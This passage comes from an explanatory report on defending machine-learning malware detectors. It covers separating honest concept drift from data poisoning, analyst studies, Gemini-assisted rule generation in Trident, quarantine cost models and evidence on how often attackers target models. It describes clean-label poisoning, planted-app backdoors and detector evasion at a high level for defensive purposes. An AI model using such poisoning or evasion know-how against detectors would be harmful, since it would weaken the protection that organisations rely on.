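| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | 10 | 4 |

The analysts reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. They explained 57 of those correct verdicts, but only 39% of the explanations identified the actual cause. (The paper's summary counts 22 correct explanations, while its case-by-case results add up to 23.)

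The developers' traffic is the case most like a planted program. Nearly all participants recognised it as harmless, and some confirmed that it simply felt normal, but only one could explain why it was harmless. A correct guess is enough for most alarms, but not for clean-label poisoning.

Participants often complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or in a database of the organisation's machines. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked that database. Neither confidence nor experience predicted good explanations, and a participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest. A fixed sequence of checks might therefore help more than assigning strange files to the most senior analyst, though the study didn't test that.

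The study may understate what the analysts knew, because they had about five minutes per case and the researchers gave no credit for vague answers or for repeating the alarm's name. The study also covered only one centre. But the cases had ordinary causes in a familiar network, with records that could confirm them, so manipulation of a model would probably be harder to diagnose.

The form of an explanation also affects how well people judge an alert. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students on simulated alerts, each with a recommendation from an AI system. Participants classified each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Their accuracy was 65% when they saw only the system's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with an explanation of what would change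 the recommendation, and 82% with the confidence and a rationale they could open. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

Participants saw some form of explanation with every alert, so the results don't show how they would have done without one. The benign anomaly category is fairly close to drift, but no category covered manipulation of the model. The written rationales were the quickest to use, and novices tended to accept them uncritically. An analyst under time pressure could accept a fluent explanation of a planted file just as uncritically.

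### Help from language models

Language models can read sandbox reports and write such rationales. *Trident* used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge 500 malicious and 500 benign programs from their reports. The model caught 96.2% of the malware but labelled 8.8% of the benign programs as malicious. That false positive rate is far too high for a feed in which most files are harmless, though newer models may do better.

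One of the false alarms shows how an analyst could check a language model's reasoning. The program had a valid signature, and no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it, but Gemini labelled it suspicious, partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had Gemini write a rule to detect that behaviour and ran it on 7,006 benign programs. It matched 158 of them, or 2.3%, so the behaviour was unusual but hardly proof of malware. An analyst could check the label-printing program the same way, by counting how many older programs also carry data they never read.

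Trident tests all its rules this way and discards any that match even one benign program. After this and a few technical checks, 8,648 of the 13,998 rules remained. The system then takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model and a conventional detector that examines files without running them. If the rules are uncertain and the other two disagree, the system uses the conventional detector's score.

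Over the 12 months after training, Trident caught 96.4% of malware and flagged 0.03% of benign programs. The conventional detector caught 93.6% and flagged 0.10%. With monthly retraining, it caught 95.8% and flagged 0.08%. Trident needed no retraining, probably because malware's behaviour changes more slowly than its files do. For example, a program from a new family, fynloski, got past the conventional detector, but the rules caught it because it behaved like older families.

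The malware in this test dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini might have encountered it during training. The researchers therefore wrote new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% caught in the older data. The 2026 test included no new benign programs, so it doesn't show how often they would set off false alarms.

Agreement among Trident's three parts also doesn't show why someone submitted a file, which an analyst needs to know when an explanation looks strange. A planted harmless program, for example, should get three votes for "benign", all of them correct. The system might still help an analyst clear a suspected piece of malware or identify a new family.

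### What no study has measured

No study has measured how accurately analysts tell drift from manipulation when they see a model's explanations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2015 to 2026 on filtering, prioritising, correlating and contextualising alerts. An analyst can do all four tasks well without finding out whether someone is targeting the detector.

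Even general evidence on human diagnosis is scarce. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents for tests of whether analysts can correctly explain their own decisions and found one relevant study, with four participants.

*ContextBuddy* (2025), a user study of AI help with intrusion alerts, used a method that could fill part of this gap. Each participant investigated 12 alerts, with closely matched alerts for each form of help so that differences in performance would come from the help, not the alerts. A study of drift and manipulation could likewise match each planted program with a genuine new one that has similar attributions. It would have to score analysts on the cause they identify as well as their verdict.

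## What it costs to treat every anomaly as an attack

An analyst who can't tell drift from manipulation still has to decide what to do with the flagged file. The right choice depends on which mistake does more harm and how often each cause occurs. Quarantining every anomaly makes sense if admitting a manipulated sample is far worse than holding back an honest one, while retraining on every anomaly makes sense if manipulation is rare enough to ignore.

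### When a flag deserves quarantine

Let p be the chance that a flagged sample is manipulated. Cq is the cost of wrongly quarantining honest drift, and Cm is the cost of admitting a manipulated sample. Quarantine is a mistake only if the sample is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cq. Admitting the sample is a mistake only if it is manipulated, so that choice has an expected cost of p × Cm. Quarantine is cheaper when p × Cm is greater than (1 − p) × Cq, which rearranges to

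p > Cq / (Cq + Cm)

If quarantining a legitimate sample does as much harm as admitting a manipulated one, the team should quarantine only samples that are more likely than not to be manipulated. If admitting a manipulated sample does 50 times as much harm, the probability threshold for quarantine drops to 1/51, or about 2%.

In an invented example, a monitor flags 1,000 samples, of which 10 are manipulated. A test catches 90% of the manipulated samples but also raises a false alarm on 20% of the honest ones. It produces 9 true alarms and 198 false ones, so a sample that tests positive has only a 4.3% chance of being manipulated. If Cm is 50 times Cq, the threshold for quarantine is about 2%, so the team should quarantine samples that test positive, even though 22 out of 23 will be honest. Without the test, each flagged sample has a 1% chance of being manipulated, which is below the threshold,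 so the team would do better to admit them all than to quarantine them all.

The answer depends on the base rate, the share of flagged samples that are manipulated. The table uses the same invented test and costs.

| Manipulated samples per 1,000 flags | Chance without a test | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result | What to quarantine after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
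| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.01% | Nothing |
| 10 | 1% | 4.3% | 0.1% | Positives |
| 50 | 5% | 19% | 0.7% | Positives |
| 200 | 20% | 53% | 3% | Everything |

A team with no test should quarantine every flag if at least about 20 in 1,000 flags are manipulated. A test that raises too many false alarms is little better than none. DUBIOUS had a 72% error rate on unfamiliar Gmail traffic. If the test in the original example had a false-alarm rate that high, a positive result would mean a 1.2% chance of manipulation, and the team should ignore it.

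The cost ratio is hard to estimate because the harm from one sample depends on the others in its group. The narrow Android backdoor in *Jigsaw Puzzle* took about 100 planted apps. If a working backdoor did as much damage as 5,000 wrongly quarantined apps, each planted app's share would equal the damage from 50 of them, which is one way to arrive at the ratio in the example. Similarly, holding back one honest app built on a new framework does almost no harm, but holding back all of them stops the detector from learning the framework.

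Research offers little help in setting the ratio. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 adversarial machine learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and those counted expenses but not the attacker's or defender's working time.

### Analyst hours and blocked software

Treating every anomaly as an attack immediately takes up analysts' time. At an average company's estimated 80 labels a day, clearing all 1,000 flags in the example would take twelve and a half days, while clearing the 207 positives would take less than three. Both figures are optimistic, because tracing a file's origin takes longer than labelling it and an attacker can deliberately lengthen the queue.

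In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company network, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, to measure how false alarms draw analysts' attention away from real attacks. Simple rules that match known bad patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Analysts who worked down from the highest score and could tolerate only 100 false alarms a day would find 1% of the attacks. A system that combined weak signals, and gave less weight to rules that fire often, found 49% with ten false alarms a day.

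A team that alerts on every anomaly can find fewer attacks as a result. The problem is worse at larger companies. In a simulation, making the network ten times larger halved the share of attacks that analysts could find within the same budget. The simulation had unusually complete logs, so a real team would probably do worse. A language model can shorten the queue of alerts, but in Canale's tests it dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks it was given, along with 90% of the false alarms.

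Treating every anomaly as an attack also means flagging legitimate software. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, as a filter that sends suspicious Windows files to a sandbox. MalConv sent only 0.09% of benign files built with familiar developer tools, but 29.9% of benign files built with a set of tools missing from its training data. Those files included parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell, which many organisations rely on. A stricter threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the network gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999.

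Sending a harmless file to a sandbox takes a few minutes, but blocking it as part of a presumed attack could stop people from working. The choice of features may matter as much as the policy, since the performance of a decision-tree model that used each file's structure barely dropped on the same unfamiliar software.

### A detector starved of updates

The slower harm is that a detector gets worse when it can't learn from new samples. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that the F1 score of a detector trained on a year of Android apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. On data from 2012 to 2018, a detector that was never updated missed an average of 38% of malware. With 200 newly labelled apps a month, the best earlier retraining method missed 14% and the paper's method missed 9%.

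In newer measurements over a longer period, Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. The table shows the results for a boosted-tree model.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out apps from 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

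The averages hide large differences between years, but the direction is clear. The ageing model also flagged fewer benign apps. The decline of a detector deprived of new training data may therefore go unnoticed for a while, because customers complain about blocked software but rarely know about malware that got through.

Windows detectors seem to age more slowly. The F1 score of the conventional detector in *Trident* fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. The detector missed fewer than 5% of samples from known families for nine months, then 11%, 14% and 15% in the last three. But it missed half of the samples from new families in the first month, when those samples made up only 3.4% of the malware.

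All of these studies compare updating a detector with not updating it. A team that quarantines anomalies can still retrain on everything else, so it should lose less than these figures suggest, though how much less is unclear. *Trident* cites earlier work in which retraining on a random 1% of each month's files did about as well as more complicated ways of choosing them, so a detector may not need the strangest files. But a random sample still contains some strange files, while a strict quarantine removes them all. The missing experiment is to retrain one detector on everything and another on everything except the anomalies, then compare their performance over time.

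### The cost of trusting every anomaly

Admitting every anomaly keeps the detector current, but one successful attack can have serious consequences. A backdoor like the one in *Jigsaw Puzzle* could do harm for months before anyone noticed. The team would then have to find the planted files, retrain the model and work out which past verdicts were wrong.

New training data can harm a model without any attacker, so a company has a reason to check it even if it believes nobody is targeting the model. Chen and colleagues mention DroidEvolver, an Android detector that labelled new apps itself and retrained on those labels to save analysts the work. Later research found that its own labelling mistakes quickly poisoned it.

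Teaching a system to ignore alarms that have been harmless before carries a similar risk. Canale tested rules that learned which alarms normal activity set off and then suppressed them, much as security teams keep lists of exceptions. This reduced false alarms, but it cut recall by two-thirds on types of attack that Canale had left out while tuning the rules.

### How often attackers target models

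Which of these problems matters more depends on the base rate of attacks, and the evidence on that is thin. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They then got data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists these as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

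*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. It treats more than 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial methods. "Evaded" seems too strong, since the detector had sent the pages for human review and most were only unfamiliar. But the paper's conclusion is reasonable for the rest, because someone who blurs a logo so that software can't recognise it is manipulating the detector, however crude the method.

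The sample can't give a base rate because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. Pages it confidently misjudged as legitimate would never have reached the experts. The sample also covers phishing, where attackers can edit a page in minutes, but not poisoning.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial machine learning. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used a model's gradients to avoid detection. It describes simple changes that need no knowledge of the model as more practical. This suggests that the sophisticated attacks in research papers are rare, but simpler manipulation may not be.

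*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a case in which researchers bypassed a commercial detector from the security company Proofpoint. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews this kind of case and points out that when academics attack a real product without malice, it is often unclear who else would want to attack it. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but they don't show how often it happens.

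Poisoning is even harder to count. A company with a backdoored detector would see normal accuracy and have nothing to report, so an empty incident database is only weak evidence that poisoning never happens. The lack of reports should make a team doubt that half its anomalies are attacks, but the team can't use it to determine whether 1 or 10 of every 1,000 flagged samples are manipulated. In the invented example, the team would quarantine nothing at the lower rate and every positive at the higher one.

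Attacks in general are becoming more common. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of these attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

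An increase in attacks on companies could make a flag weaker evidence of manipulation, because it doesn't necessarily bring more attacks on their models. Suppose AI-assisted attackers produce enough new malware to double the flags in the invented example from 1,000 to 2,000, while the number of manipulated samples stays at 10. The base rate halves, and the chance of manipulation after a positive result falls from 4.3% to 2.2%, barely above the threshold. If the number of manipulated samples also doubles, the chance stays at 4.3%.

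Deliberate manipulation could grow faster than other attacks, though this is speculation for now. Martin describes tools that run cheaply, search exhaustively and learn from their failures, which would suit an attacker who keeps altering a file until a detector accepts it. The tools are noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may not be. On 1 December, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculus for all organisations. A team that estimated its base rate of manipulation a year ago should probably revisit it.

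### Policies between the extremes

A team can decide separately whether to let customers run an unfamiliar program and whether to train on it. The analyst, for example, let customers run the label-printing software but kept it out of the training data. This avoids the cost of blocked software, so Cq falls. If keeping a program out of training costs a tenth as much as also blocking it, and the other costs stay the same, the threshold drops from 2% to 0.2%. At that threshold, the team would keep an untested flagged file with a 1% chance of manipulation out of the next training set. Whether to let the program run depends on a separate estimate of the chance that it is malware.

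The saving is real only if the detector works well without the quarantined samples. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* suggests that it might. With 200 labelled samples a month, its method matched the accuracy achieved by labelling 75% of the data, while ordinary continued training of an existing model needed 500. A team labelling 80 samples a day would finish 200 in two and a half days, so it might have time to check where each one came from. But each planted file has more influence in a smaller set.

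Another option is to delay retraining. Within a month, antivirus engines may correct their labels, a burst of uploads from one account may become visible, and publishers may answer questions. The *Trident* figures suggest that detectors would lose little performance on known Windows families in that time. Android detectors would probably lose more, given how much Chen and colleagues' detector lost in six months. A delay alone doesn't prevent clean-label poisoning, so someone has to use the time to investigate.

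A team can also retrain only when it detects drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classifiers that tell Android malware families apart. A neural network's accuracy averaged 0.825 with no retraining, 0.967 with regular retraining, and 0.949 when retrained only after a drift alarm, which cut the number of retrainings by more than 65%. The models were tuned on the test data, so the accuracies are upper bounds, but the differences are more reliable because all three versions had the same advantage. Retraining on alarms means that the model is updated when the data look strangest, so an attacker who can fake drift can choose when that happens.

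Retraining less often also gives attackers more time against an unchanged detector. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. But in the later *REPLICANT* results, most attacks still worked after regular retraining, which suggests that a short delay would reduce protection only slightly.

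Stricter checks for untrusted sources may bring the most benefit for the effort, because they use what a team already knows about the base rate. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 flags in the invented example come from a public upload feed and include 9 of the 10 manipulated samples. The other 600 come from established publishers and customers. The table compares five policies, counting a wrongly quarantined sample as 1 and an admitted manipulated sample as 50.

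| Policy | Honest samples held back | Manipulated samples admitted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine every flag | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Admit every flag | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Quarantine every flag from the public feed | 391 | 1 | 441 |
| Test every flag and quarantine positives | 198 | 1 | 248 |
| Test only the public feed and quarantine positives | 78 | 1.9 | 173 |

Quarantining everything is the most expensive policy here, costing nearly twice as much as doing nothing. Testing only the public feed is the cheapest, although it lets through slightly more manipulated samples than testing everything. If a file from an established publisher tested positive, the chance that it had been manipulated would be only 0.7%, so acting on the result would cost more than it saved.

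Ordinary security controls can support these policies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends measures such as restricting who can get predictions from a model and auditing how they use them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which a spammer has to get past every layer and the early layers block attacks that depend on many attempts. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies run them as parts of larger systems.

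An attacker can get past source checks by stealing a publisher's credentials or spending months building a good record. That takes more effort than uploading files to a public feed, and Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence is worthwhile if it makes an attack too demanding for most attackers. But source checks also disadvantage honest newcomers. A small developer with no history and an unusual compiler will look much like an attacker, and will wait longest for the detector to learn to classify its software as harmless.
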